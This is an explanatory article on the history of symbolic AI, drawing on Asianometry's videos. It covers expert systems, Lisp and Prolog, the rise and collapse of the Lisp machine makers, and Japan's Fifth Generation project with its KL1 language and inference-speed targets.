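# Asianometry on earlier AI booms: Lisp machines and Japan's Fifth Generation project

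## Jon Y's channel and the AI of the 1950s to 1970s

Asianometry is a YouTube channel of researched video essays on semiconductors, the history of computing and Asian industry. Its author, Jon Yu, publishes as Jon Y. Some of the essays cover earlier bets on artificial intelligence (AI), notably two from the 1980s. American firms sold Lisp machines, single-user computers with a processor and system software designed to run Lisp, the language of most American AI research at the time. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers for logical inference. The project failed commercially, according to Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025), though it advanced the theory of logic programming. Both bets relied on the same idea of AI, in which people write down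 symbols and rules and a machine manipulates them.

### The author and his method

Yu grew up in Southern California and worked in Silicon Valley for about ten years after college, mostly in marketing and advertising, as he recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with Jon Yu About YouTube and Making Semiconductors*. He also tried programming for half a year, which went badly by his own account in Asian Century Stocks' *10 Questions with Jon Y at Asianometry*. After a rough time at one company, he freelanced for a year, applied for jobs in four Asian cities and took the best offer, which came from Taipei. He expected to stay six months but was still there eight years later.

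Jon Y started the channel in 2017 as a favour to his mother, who wanted to know what he was doing in Taiwan. He filmed a statue park and other sights for her until he ran out of places to visit, then turned to China and Taiwan more generally. Commenters complained that he should rename the channel "Chinanometry", so he widened its range. He began covering chips partly because TSMC, the country's giant chip manufacturer, is hard to ignore when living in Taiwan, and partly because his father designs analog chips.

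ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge* has Yu's fullest description of how he works. He is drawn to the history of a technology before the technology itself. He might start with an article or a blog post, go on to scientific papers and finish with textbooks, by which time he keeps seeing the same points. He reads Japanese technical papers with Google Translate, and has more trouble finding the right search phrases than reading the results. People who worked in the industry in the 1980s sometimes write to him after a video. Because YouTube pays by the view, he can only occasionally cover a subject that few people will watch.

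Jon Y's videos are secondary history by a well-read outsider, and they contain some mistakes. Commenters on Asianometry's *How Nvidia Won AI* (2022) pointed out that Nvidia's GeForce 256 graphics card came out in 1999, not 1996. Another viewer complained that a chart's cut-off axis exaggerated the gap between Nvidia's gaming and data-centre revenue. Neither mistake changes the video's main account, but both are reasons to check his dates and figures against first-hand accounts.

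The videos are free on YouTube. In January 2025 Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the technology business, began offering transcripts and podcast versions to subscribers of its Stratechery Plus bundle. The channel then had over 768,000 subscribers. By 20 August 2026 it had 957,000 subscribers and 713 videos, according to OutlierKit's *Asianometry YouTube channel analysis*.

### His videos on AI and its hardware

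Yu was making Asianometry videos about AI hardware before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *How Nvidia Won AI* follows the company from graphics cards to its dominance of AI computing. *The Coming AI Chip Boom* (2022) starts from the observation that graphics chips run neural networks well although nobody designed them to, which left room for competitors with specialised chips. Hear This Idea's August 2023 interview with Yu, *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, draws on both videos and on *AI's Hardware Problem*.

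Other relevant titles appear in Asianometry's older podcast feed, in a 2025 listing of its newer feed, and in two 2026 summaries on the website Xevol, *Why is Japan So Weak in Software?* and *The Japanese AI Boom Needs A Little More Ambition*.

| Video | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *How Nvidia Won AI* | 20 February 2022 | From graphics cards to AI |
| *Floorplanning a Better Chip with AI* | Podcast, 1 June 2022 | Google's use of machine learning to lay out chips |
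| *The Coming AI Chip Boom* | 10 July 2022 | Chips specialised for neural networks |
| *AI's Hardware Problem* | By August 2023 | Limits of AI hardware |
| *Running Neural Networks on Meshes of Light* | Podcast, 19 July 2023 | Neural networks on optical hardware |
| *A Cult AI Computer's Boom and Bust* | 8 June 2025 | Lisp machines |
| *Legends of the RISC Wars* | Podcast, 2025 | Competing processor designs of the 1980s and 1990s |
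| *Japanese Peril Created the Internet* | Podcast, 2025 | American reaction to Japanese supercomputers |
| *Why is Japan So Weak in Software?* | By February 2026 | MITI's software projects and their failures |
| *The Japanese AI Boom Needs A Little More Ambition* | By February 2026 | Japan's present AI industry |
| *Silicon Valley Thinks TSMC is Braking the AI Boom* | By August 2026 | Chip supply and AI |

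Only *A Cult AI Computer's Boom and Bust* is mainly about a past AI boom. The video in the table that comes closest to the Fifth Generation project is the one on Japanese software, which covers other MITI efforts, including a 1966 to 1971 project to outdo IBM, the dominant American computer maker. According to Xevol's summary of the video, the company responsible for the project's software received a quarter of the budget and closed in 1972.

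### Symbolic AI and the first winter

The AI of the 1980s had displaced a rival approach, in which machines learned from examples. Frank Rosenblatt built one such machine, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes its crude 400-pixel camera, which fed 512 adjustable weights that drove eight outputs. During training, the machine changed the weights until its outputs matched the examples. The US Navy funded it, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a later version to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

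In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on what a single layer of weights cannot do. A perceptron unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. No unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can switch on when exactly one input is 1 and stay off otherwise. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, the unit must switch on for either input alone, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*, and therefore *a* + *b* > 2*t*. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative, and 2*t* is at least as large as *t*. Therefore *a* + *b* > *t*, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. Extra layers remove this limit, but training them requires a way to adjust weights that lie along many overlapping paths. A practical method became widely known only in 1986.

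Herb Simon and Allen Newell had made a different idea central to the field, that brains and computers are both machines for processing symbols. Their approach, now called symbolic AI, uses explicit symbols and rules written by people, whereas the Perceptron adjusted itself to data. Shakey, a 1960s robot from the research institute SRI, used symbolic AI. It translated its sensor readings into a model of the room, planned a course of action inside that model and then tried to carry out the plan.

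Such programs would need a lot of knowledge to handle language. The sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike, but "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second. To parse them correctly, a program needs stored information that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Symbolic researchers concluded that someone would have to write that kind of knowledge down.

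Search was the other difficulty. A program with ten options at every step faces a million possible sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve, so methods that worked on a toy problem could become useless on a slightly larger one. The mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" a main criticism in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), his report for Britain's Science Research Council. He judged that the field had fallen far short of its promises. British support for AI shrank sharply afterwards, and only a few universities kept substantial groups.

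The US government had spent millions of dollars on automatic translation for the CIA and the military without getting a usable system. The Open University's *From boom to bust* describes a marked slowdown in research in the early 1970s and deep cuts to almost every part of AI that relied on federal money. This was the first AI winter, the term for a period when funding and interest fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations.

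*Perceptrons* probably deserves only some of the blame it often gets for these cuts. The book was about neural networks, but the cuts also hit symbolic programs unrelated to Rosenblatt's machine. The failure of machine translation and the combinatorial explosion in search better explain those cuts. *Perceptrons* did help determine who would benefit from the recovery. According to Communications of the ACM, neural networks had vanished from the textbooks by the time AI entered mainstream computer science teaching in the 1980s, and much of the work on pattern recognition continued in engineering schools.

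### An expert system by hand

Researchers recovered by narrowing their goal from general intelligence to single tasks that specialists could describe in rules. They built expert systems, programs that apply these hand-written rules to jobs such as diagnosing a disease or configuring a computer.

Here is a toy version with three rules (simplified, and not medical advice):

1. If the child has a fever and a red rash, then the child has a rash illness.
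2. If the child has a rash illness and white spots inside the cheeks, then the child has measles.
3. If the child has measles, then keep the child home from school.

A separate piece of software, the inference engine, applies the rules. Say a nurse types in three facts: fever, red rash and white spots inside the cheeks. The engine compares the rules with the list of facts. Only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "rash illness" to the list. Now rule 2 also matches, so the engine adds "measles". That triggers rule 3, and the advice to keep the child home appears on the screen. No rule can add a new fact, so the engine stops.

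This is forward chaining, from facts to conclusions. An engine can also chain backwards. If the nurse asks whether the child has measles, the engine finds the rule that ends in measles, which requires a rash illness and white spots. It then goes back to rule 1 for the rash illness, and prompts the nurse only for the facts these rules need. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that identified serious bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics, chained backwards through several hundred rules. With either method, the program can print the rules it used, so a doctor can see where an answer came from and dispute it.

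If the child arrives on the third day of the rash, the white spots of measles have often faded, and the engine concludes only "rash illness". A doctor might ask about vaccinations or whether any classmates were ill, but the program has no rule about classmates. It can also make a diagnosis where none applies. If someone enters the original three findings for a doll with a painted face that has been lying on a radiator, the program diagnoses measles and recommends keeping the doll home from school, because its three rules don't define what a child is.

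The obvious fix is a fourth rule: a rash illness plus contact with a measles case means measles. But that rule also applies to a child with scarlet fever whose sister has measles, so it needs an exception, and someone has to check the exception against every other rule. The number of possible combinations grows from eight with three yes-or-no findings to more than a million with twenty, too many for any specialist to review. This is a large part of why the systems of the 1980s were, according to The Open University, hard to maintain and prone to failure.

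Some designers added confidence values to the rules. If rule 1 had a confidence of 0.9 and rule 2 had 0.8, the program might multiply them and diagnose measles with a confidence of 0.72. But it was hard to justify a number like 0.9. Communications of the ACM calls the rules behind such estimates arbitrary. By the mid-1980s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl was developing networks that handled uncertainty with proper probability theory.

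The method could still be useful within a closed domain. From 1980, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts belonged in a customer's order. A parts catalogue is much easier to handle than a child's illness because the company decides what is in it. Successes like this drew in start-ups and large firms, and attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986. Companies continued to automate decisions with encoded rules in the 1990s, after the enthusiasm had faded, and called it business logic.

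### Lisp and Prolog

Two programming languages served this kind of AI, and they ask different things of the programmer. In Lisp, which John McCarthy created in the late 1950s, one writes functions that say how to get an answer. Suppose Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cat's parent, and the program should find Cat's grandparent:

```
(defvar *parents* '((bob . ann) (cat . bob)))
(defun parent (x) (cdr (assoc x *parents*)))
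(defun grandparent (x) (parent (parent x)))
```

The first line stores the family as a list of pairs, child first. The second looks a person up in the list and returns that person's parent. The third does the lookup twice to find a grandparent, so typing `(grandparent 'cat)` gives `ANN`. The program has the same form as its data, since each line is a list in brackets. Lisp programs can therefore build and change other Lisp programs, which suited researchers who wanted to experiment with rules.

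Prolog dates from the early 1970s and is the best-known language for logic programming, in which one states facts and rules and leaves the search to the machine:

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cat).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The last line means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To answer `grandparent(Who, cat)`, Prolog tries the first fact, which sets Who to Ann and Y to Bob. It then looks for a fact that Bob is a parent of Cat, finds it, and reports Ann. If the second step had failed, Prolog would have gone back and tried the next fact.

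Prolog can also use the same three lines to answer the reverse question, `grandparent(ann, Who)`, with Cat, whereas the Lisp version needs a new function. But the Prolog programmer has less control over the search, and carelessly stated rules can make it very long, which brings back the combinatorial explosion. Many branches of such a search are independent, though, so in principle separate processors could explore them at the same time. MITI's planners built their programme around that possibility, while the American companies built machines for Lisp.

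## Lisp machines from MIT prototype to market collapse, 1974 to 1993

In June 2025 Jon Y covered the Lisp machine in *A Cult AI Computer's Boom and Bust*. According to the episode's description, users gave the machines up only when the silicon in PCs had become 50,000 times faster. Some former users still miss them. But the companies that built them were in trouble by 1987, when ordinary chips had improved by far less than that.

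### Why researchers wanted their own computers

Around 1980, fifteen researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory shared a single computer with a 1 MHz processor and 2 megabytes of memory, according to Dan Weinreb's *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. Weinreb co-founded Symbolics, which became the largest maker of Lisp machines. The shared computer switched rapidly between its users, an arrangement called time-sharing. This suited people who needed the processor only now and then, but a large Lisp program needed it continuously. David Moon, another Symbolics founder, wrote in *Symbolics Architecture* (1987) that work on large programs had to wait for off-peak hours.

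Memory was a harder limit. A Lisp list is a chain of two-part cells, in which one part points to an element and the other to the next cell. On the PDP-10, the lab's usual type of computer, a word of memory had 36 bits, so a cell fitted into one word with 18 bits for each pointer. But an 18-bit pointer can address only 2^18, or 262,144, words, which is a little over a megabyte. Wider pointers would have required two words per cell and drastic changes to the Lisp system. *Symbolics, Inc*, a paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and other MIT students, takes this point from the 1979 thesis of Tom Knight, one of the machine's designers. Knight also compared the code for a short factorial function, which took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on his machine.

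Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway started work on a single-user computer for Lisp in 1974. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based partly on industry interviews, dates the first prototype to that year, but a timeline in KubeDojo's *The Lisp Machine Bubble* lists it as running only in 1976. The group built half a dozen of an improved version and then another 25. These machines had windows, a mouse and a graphics display when most computer users had a screen of 24 lines of text. They were also noisy, so Knight planned to keep them out of the offices and connect each one to whichever screen and keyboard needed it.

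### What the hardware did

The MIT design led to Symbolics' main product line, the 3600 family, which Moon's article describes. Each word of memory had 36 bits. For a number, 32 bits held the value and two held a tag that marked it as an integer or a floating-point number. For other kinds of data, 28 bits held an address and six held the tag. With 28-bit addresses, a program could use 1,024 times as many words as on the PDP-10. Most of those words were on disk at any moment, and the virtual memory system moved them into main memory in blocks of 256 when the program needed them.

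The two remaining bits saved space in lists. The list `(BOB RAY)` normally takes four words, two for the elements and two for the pointers that link them. If the elements are adjacent in memory, the pointers are unnecessary, so the 3600 could store the list in two words. A code on the first word meant "the next element follows", and a code on the second meant "the list ends here".

Lisp programs consist largely of small functions that call one another. A computer keeps track of these calls on a stack, an area of memory where each function puts its inputs and temporary values on top of those of the function that called it. The 3600 kept the top 1,024 words of the stack in fast memory close to the processor, and could call a simple function and return from it in fewer than 20 clock cycles. Moon wanted calls to be fast because programmers may otherwise merge small functions into long ones that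 are hard to maintain.

The processor carried out each instruction as one or more smaller steps, called microcode. Adding two integers took a single step, but searching a list for an item, which was also one instruction, ran a whole microcode routine.

Lisp programs also constantly create lists and soon stop using most of them. The system found objects that nothing referred to any more and reused their space, a process called garbage collection. The tags made this reliable because the system could always distinguish an address from a number that looked like one. The system searched mainly among recently created objects, which are the most likely to be garbage. According to Moon, the four extra bits per word added about 10 per cent to the main memory a machine needed and 11 per cent to the disk space.

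### One addition on two processors

Suppose a program has to add `a` and `b`. In Lisp a variable can hold a value of any type, so the processor might find two integers, an integer and a fraction, or something that it cannot add at all. On a 3600 these steps took place at the same time, within one clock cycle:

1. The stack memory supplied both values.
2. The arithmetic unit added them as integers and checked whether the result was too large.
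3. The tag unit checked that both values really were integers.
4. The decoder prepared the next instruction.

If `a` is 3 and `b` is 4, the check succeeds and the processor stores 7. If `b` is 4.5, the processor discards the integer sum and switches to microcode that converts 3 to 3.0 and adds again, which takes longer. If `b` is the symbol `BOB`, the program stops with an error message.

An ordinary processor has no tag unit, so the Lisp compiler must put the tag inside the 32-bit word and generate extra instructions to check it. In one common scheme, every integer ends in two zero bits. This amounts to multiplying by four, so 3 becomes 12 and 4 becomes 16. Once both words are in the processor, the addition goes like this:

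1. Combine the two words so that a bit is 1 if it is 1 in either of them.
2. Test whether the last two bits of the combination are zero.
3. If they are not, jump to a slower routine for other types.
4. Add the original words: 12 + 16 = 28, which stands for 7.
5. If the result is too large, jump to another routine.

The programmer can shorten this by declaring that `a` and `b` are integers, which leaves only the fourth step. But if `b` holds the address of a list by mistake, the processor adds 12 to the address and continues with a meaningless result. Moon argued that special hardware removed this choice between speed and safety.

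Moon also compared the speed of the Symbolics 3640 with that of conventional machines. The 3640 ran Boyer, a standard Lisp test from the computer scientist Richard Gabriel's collection, 2.1 times as fast as Motorola's general-purpose 68020 chip, even though the 68020 ran with its safety checks off. But on a Fortran test, the VAX, a popular minicomputer, was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640.

However, Moon wanted to compare designs rather than products, so he had scaled the Motorola's result down from 16 MHz to 10 MHz. At the chip's real speed, the 3640's lead on the Boyer benchmark shrinks to a factor of about 1.3. Symbolics had a faster model, and Moon warned readers not to take such figures very seriously, but they suggest that by January 1987 raw speed was no longer much of a reason to buy a Lisp machine.

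In a 1985 technical summary, Symbolics put its machine's software at more than half a million lines, all written in Lisp and open to the user. Tim Daly, who had a Symbolics machine for about five years, described its appeal in Amoroso's *The lost cause of the Lisp machines* (2025), an online discussion. When a program hit a bug, Daly could go back through the chain of function calls, correct the code, rewind and let the program continue. Daly called the machine a "mind-expression machine" and said that people who had never lived with one would not understand.

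### How one lab produced two companies

By 1980 Xerox, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were asking for machines, but MIT did not want to become a manufacturer. Greenblatt proposed a company that would take no outside investment, with himself as chief executive. According to Weinreb, the others on the project thought a hardware company needed capital and doubted that Greenblatt could run one. Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), and most of the others joined Symbolics under Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the lab.

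Richard Stallman, a programmer who stayed at the lab, has long told this as a story of betrayal. In passages Weinreb quotes, Stallman says that Symbolics hired away all the lab's programmers, left it helpless and then stopped it from adding Symbolics' improvements to MIT's system. Stallman responded by writing equivalents of Symbolics' new features. Weinreb answers that Symbolics hired only four full-time people and one half-time person from the lab, that the same people would have left if there had been a single company, and that LMI had signed the same licence. He also says that Symbolics caught Stallman looking at its code.

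Weinreb had a stake in the matter, but he names all the founders and where each had worked, and his list supports the count. The list does not show how badly the lab suffered. But the five included Knight, Holloway and Moon, and with Greenblatt also gone, the lab had lost most of the people who built the machine.

Greenblatt could not avoid outside investors for long. LMI had sold only 23 machines, each built by hand, by the end of 1983. That year Texas Instruments bought a quarter of the company, and by late 1985 investors had put in $40 million, according to Phillips. Symbolics took venture capital from the start. It shipped the 3600 late but went public in November 1984.

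### The market at its height

The first LMI machines cost about $100,000 each, which was a lot for one person's computer, but the alternative was sharing a minicomputer. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *LMI Lambda* describes LMI's second model as faster and cheaper for Lisp than the expensive conventional computers of the time.

Two large companies soon pushed prices down. Texas Instruments grew tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed the design and introduced its own machine, the Explorer, in 1984. The company sold 400 Lisp machines to another MIT laboratory at prices that neither start-up could match. Xerox, which had developed its own technology, offered two models in 1985 at $9,995 and $15,865. Symbolics' price fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, according to Phillips. By the end of the decade, a Symbolics processor on a board that plugged into an Apple Macintosh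 cost about $10,000, according to the 1991 paper *The Lisp Machine*.

Phillips puts the whole market at $200 million in 1986, divided as follows:

| Company | Share in 1986 | End of its Lisp machine business |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | Filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993 |
| LMI | 13% | Filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | Dropped the Explorer in early 1991 |
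| Xerox | 9% | Spun the unit off in 1988, closed the spin-off in 1989 |
| Others | 8% | |

Phillips warns that figures for the AI industry vary widely between publications, but the share for Symbolics fits the company's accounts. Graylin and colleagues report product sales of $101.6 million and service sales of $12.6 million in the 1986 financial year, together 57 per cent of $200 million.

The industry sold few machines. Harvey Newquist, who edited the newsletter *AI Trends*, estimated in 1988 that there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world, possibly more than there were experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls the comparison with programmers hyperbole. But Phillips also concluded that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

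### How ordinary computers caught up

In the early 1980s, the Lisp machine lost its first advantage, that it gave one person a powerful computer, because Sun and Apollo sold workstations that did the same. These used mass-produced, general-purpose chips. Sun's machines and those of many competitors ran the Unix operating system, so a program written for one could move to another with little work. Symbolics, by contrast, wrote its own operating system, email and window software, and designed its own monitors.

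Better compilers removed much of the second advantage. Weinreb recalled that new techniques produced versions of Lisp for ordinary chips that were "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". Phillips describes the Symbolics machine of the mid-1980s as much more productive than a Sun, but twice the price, and says the Sun looked competitive on paper.

Lisp machines also sold in small volumes, which made new processor designs more expensive per machine. Suppose a new processor costs $30 million to design (an invented figure). A company that sells 3,000 machines has to recover $10,000 from each buyer, but one that sells 300,000 needs only $100, so it can afford to replace its design sooner. Moon conceded in 1987 that conventional hardware would always be "a couple of years ahead" in speed and price because of its larger market. If chips double in speed every 18 to 24 months,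 a two-year lead makes them 2 to 2.5 times as fast. Moon had measured the benefit of the Lisp design at a factor of 2.1 in his own test, so the delay alone could cancel it.

Moon replied that cheaper chips could not make the whole machine much cheaper, because the processor usually made up less than a quarter of a system's cost. This was true, but workstation makers also spread the cost of their software and other engineering over more buyers. Moon also argued that Lisp machine software would stay a couple of years ahead. That argument depended on customers who needed the best tools for writing new programs, and Symbolics had already sold machines to most of them.

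To keep growing, Symbolics needed customers who only wanted to run finished programs. Weinreb says the company knew this. It hoped other firms would build products on its machines and resell them. Only one, the design software company ICAD, ever sold a product that ran solely on Symbolics hardware. Other firms did not want to tie themselves to an expensive machine that could not run Unix programs.

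Many buyers had wanted the machines for expert systems, which also proved disappointing. Some worked well. American Express used one on Symbolics machines to help staff spot fraudulent card use, and Weinreb cites a return on investment of 45 to 67 per cent a year. But Phillips found that companies put very few of the expert systems of the 1980s into regular use. The data these systems needed was usually in databases that corporate programmers had written in other languages, and few of those programmers knew Lisp. Weinreb dates the backlash to around 1988. Cuts in US military research funding, on which many of Symbolics' customers had depended, came at about the same time.

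### Hardware or market?

Symbolics made mistakes. In 1984 it began selling its next model before the machine was ready, and customers stopped ordering the current one. It signed ten-year leases on offices it never filled and could not sublet. Its president, Brian Sear, wanted to concentrate on existing products, while Noftsker wanted new hardware, and both left in 1988. Graylin and colleagues blame the company's failure mainly on such mismanagement. They also report that the board cancelled a project to run Lisp programs on Intel's 386 chip, which might have given Symbolics a cheap way to reach ordinary users.

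However, management cannot be the main explanation, because all four leading manufacturers left the market. Texas Instruments and Xerox were large companies with other income and experienced managers, and LMI made different financial and product choices from Symbolics. Knight, who worked with Symbolics from the beginning, told Phillips that its management and marketing were never better than mediocre, but that it would probably have struggled even if both had been good.

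Competition from cheaper workstations probably started the decline, and disappointment with expert systems then drove away customers whose purchases might have slowed it. Symbolics' product sales fell by 19 per cent in the 1987 financial year, and LMI went bankrupt that April, both before the backlash that Weinreb dates to 1988. The next year Symbolics' product sales fell by another 32 per cent, to $55.6 million. Its income from training and consulting doubled over the two years but did not make up for the lost sales.

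The disappointment also meant that Symbolics could not make up for its hardware problems by selling its admired software for other companies' computers. It did develop a version of Lisp for PCs, but Weinreb concludes that interest in the language had declined too much by then. Phillips found that expert system companies did better if they started in a standard language or switched to one early, which suggests that customers still wanted some of what these programs did but no longer wanted to buy Lisp with them.

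Weinreb recommends Gabriel's essays for a broader explanation, beginning with *Worse Is Better*. In it, Gabriel, who helped design the standard version of Lisp, argued that a simple, imperfect system can beat a better one because it is easier to move to new machines, and that its users then improve it. His main example is Unix. The argument fits the Lisp machine's failure well, but it makes the hardware and market explanations hard to separate, because cheap chips spread Unix, Unix attracted programs, and those programs gave customers a reason to buy more cheap chips.

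### When the machine really ended

Symbolics went bankrupt on 28 January 1993, according to Phillips, who cites Newquist's 1994 history of the industry, *The Brain Makers*. Graylin and colleagues date the bankruptcy to "a few years later" than the departure of Sear and Noftsker, but misprint the date of that departure as January 1998 instead of January 1988, which wrongly puts the bankruptcy after 2000. Another company, Symbolics Technology, bought the assets and was still supporting the software in 1999.

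Buyers turned to workstations when an ordinary chip came close to the 3640 on Moon's Lisp test, about two decades before the 50,000-fold speed-up in Jon Y's episode description would have been reached. A factor of 50,000 is about 15.6 doublings, which take 23 years at 18 months each or 31 years at 24 months. Counting from 1983, when the 3600 was new, the speed-up would have been reached between 2006 and 2014, too late to date the collapse.

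The remark makes more sense if it is about the most devoted users. Weinreb left Symbolics in 1988 and later worked on an airline reservation system written in Lisp, with probably the largest team of Lisp programmers, and still wished for a Lisp machine. But even these users did not need a 50,000-fold improvement to give up the original hardware. By 1999, according to Phillips, a general-purpose DEC Alpha processor could run the Symbolics software in emulation about as fast as Symbolics' own chips ever had.

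## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Western response, 1979 to 1995

While American firms were selling Lisp machines, the Japanese government funded a different kind of specialised computer for symbolic AI, designed around logic programming. Jon Y covers the surrounding policy in *Why is Japan So Weak in Software?*, though Xevol's summary of the video does not mention the Fifth Generation. According to the summary, MITI saw IBM as the main threat to Japan's computer makers, which survived partly by copying IBM's software and adapting it to display Japanese characters. A 1982 spying case over IBM's secrets led to settlements, and Fujitsu had to pay licence fees. The video also covers SIGMA, a 1980s MITI project that produced customised versions of Unix but no leap in programmers' productivity.

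Jon Y criticizes MITI for treating software as secondary to hardware. That criticism would fit the Fifth Generation less well than the projects he discusses, because the Fifth Generation's planners chose a style of programming first and then designed machines to run it.

### MITI's plan

In 1979 MITI set up a committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo to plan the computers of the 1990s. Engineers usually counted four generations of computers by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and chips with very many circuits. The fifth was to differ in its use, drawing conclusions from stored knowledge, which the planners called "knowledge information processing". McCarthy, the creator of Lisp, wrote in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that this vague term promised advances towards AI without committing anyone to a specific performance.

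MITI presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The plan was only part of Japan's computing effort, since MITI had separate national projects in supercomputing and robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*. The committee's specific targets included machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, with people correcting the rest. Japanese universities already had experience with such problems. *How AI Will Transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024), a report from Japan's science ministry, MEXT, dates their first work on language and speech to around 1960 and full-scale research on processing Japanese to the 1970s.

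The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in April 1982 to run the project. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory, led its research. McCarthy reports that Fuchi borrowed about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from the leading computer companies for three years each. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric all took part, although they competed with one another in ordinary computers. The researchers took new skills back to their companies, but this meant ICOT kept losing people it had just trained.

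The plan had stages of three, four and three years. MITI then added a year to finish and evaluate the work.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Government spending | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | About 8 billion yen | First workstations |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | About 22 billion yen | Faster workstations, a 64-processor prototype |
| Final, with the extra year | 1989–92 | About 24 billion yen | Large parallel machines |

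That makes about 54 billion yen, and some counts that include follow-on work give 57 billion. Estimates in dollars vary much more. The *New York Times* gave $400 million in a 1992 story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. That roughly matches 54 billion yen at the 1992 exchange rate, but at the 1982 rate the total is only about $217 million. Western accounts from the 1980s often gave $850 million, which was over 200 billion yen at the time. That figure was based on the expectation that the manufacturers would add large sums of their own, which they did not.

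### Logic between knowledge and hardware

Fuchi called logic programming the missing link between knowledge processing and parallel hardware. Prolog suited specialists' knowledge because their rules are already close to lines of Prolog. It also seemed to suit parallel machines, because separate processors could follow independent branches of a search. In a conventional program, each instruction may change a memory location that the next one reads, so their order matters. ICOT started with the language and developed both applications and chips from it.

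These ideas all originated outside Japan. McCarthy credits logic programming to Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London. ICOT also drew on MIT's work on "dataflow", in which an operation starts as soon as its inputs are ready. Some Japanese university scientists complained that the project still relied too much on Western ideas.

The researchers first needed computers of their own. The Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), which appeared in 1984, was designed to run Prolog, as Lisp machines were designed to run Lisp. It served one user, ran an operating system written in a form of Prolog, and used 40-bit memory words, with 8 bits for a tag and 32 for data. Its successor, the PSI-II, was about ten times as fast and used a Prolog instruction set designed by David Warren. Warren's *A view of the fifth generation and its impact* (1982) had given a personal assessment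 of the project's plan and the reactions to it.

Prolog itself was hard to run in parallel. Suppose two processors try two different facts to answer one question. They may give the same variable different values, so the system has to keep separate copies of everything that depends on it. ICOT's language for parallel machines, KL1, avoided this. It came from a design by the ICOT researcher Kazunori Ueda, in which each rule has a test, called a guard, before a vertical bar. Once a guard succeeds, the machine commits to that rule and never goes back to try another. Here is a small program for the largest of four numbers:

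```
max(X, Y, Z) :- X >= Y | Z = X.
max(X, Y, Z) :- X <  Y | Z = Y.
largest(A, B, C, D, M) :- true |
    max(A, B, P), max(C, D, Q), max(P, Q, M).
```

With 3, 8, 5 and 2, one processor can compare 3 with 8 while another compares 5 with 2. The third comparison needs P and Q, so it waits. When P becomes 8 and Q becomes 5, it runs and sets M to 8. The programmer need not write instructions for waiting, which removes a common source of errors in parallel programs.

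KL1's design sacrificed Prolog's built-in search. Prolog can answer `grandparent(Who, cat)` by trying facts until some of them fit. In KL1, a rule can't fill in the caller's blank while the machine is still choosing between rules, so the same query would wait forever for a value of Who. Programmers had to write such searches themselves. KL1 therefore suited parallel hardware but was less suited than Prolog to working with knowledge, which was the original reason for choosing logic.

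For the final stage, the manufacturers built five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), with processors connected in different ways. The largest, from Fujitsu, had 512 processors.

### The speed target

ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). One inference is roughly one use of a rule, in which the machine matches a question with the rule and replaces that question with the ones the rule contains. A standard test reverses a list of 30 items by a deliberately simple method, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 31 = 496 inferences. At 100,000 LIPS, about the best speed when the project began, that takes 5 milliseconds.

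The target for the end of the project was between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast. Chips could not supply all of this. If they double in speed every 24 months, ten years bring five doublings, or a factor of 32. At 18 months, the factor is about 100. Parallelism had to supply the rest:

- For the lower target with fast chip progress, 1,000 / 100 = 10.
- For the upper target with slow chip progress, 10,000 / 32 ≈ 310.

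These numbers of processors would be enough only if all of them were busy all the time. In practice, some steps have to wait for others. Suppose 5 per cent of a program's running time on one processor goes on steps that must run alone. Even if 256 processors share the remaining 95 per cent perfectly, the running time falls to 0.05 + 0.95/256, or about 0.054 of the original, so the program runs only about 19 times as fast.

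The project reached about 150 million LIPS, near the bottom of the planned range. That is equivalent to 256 processors, the number in Mitsubishi Electric's PIM, running at about 590,000 LIPS each. The first PSI ran at about 30,000 LIPS. So each processor had become about 20 times as fast in eight years, close to the normal pace of improvement for chips, and the rest of the increase came from using more processors.

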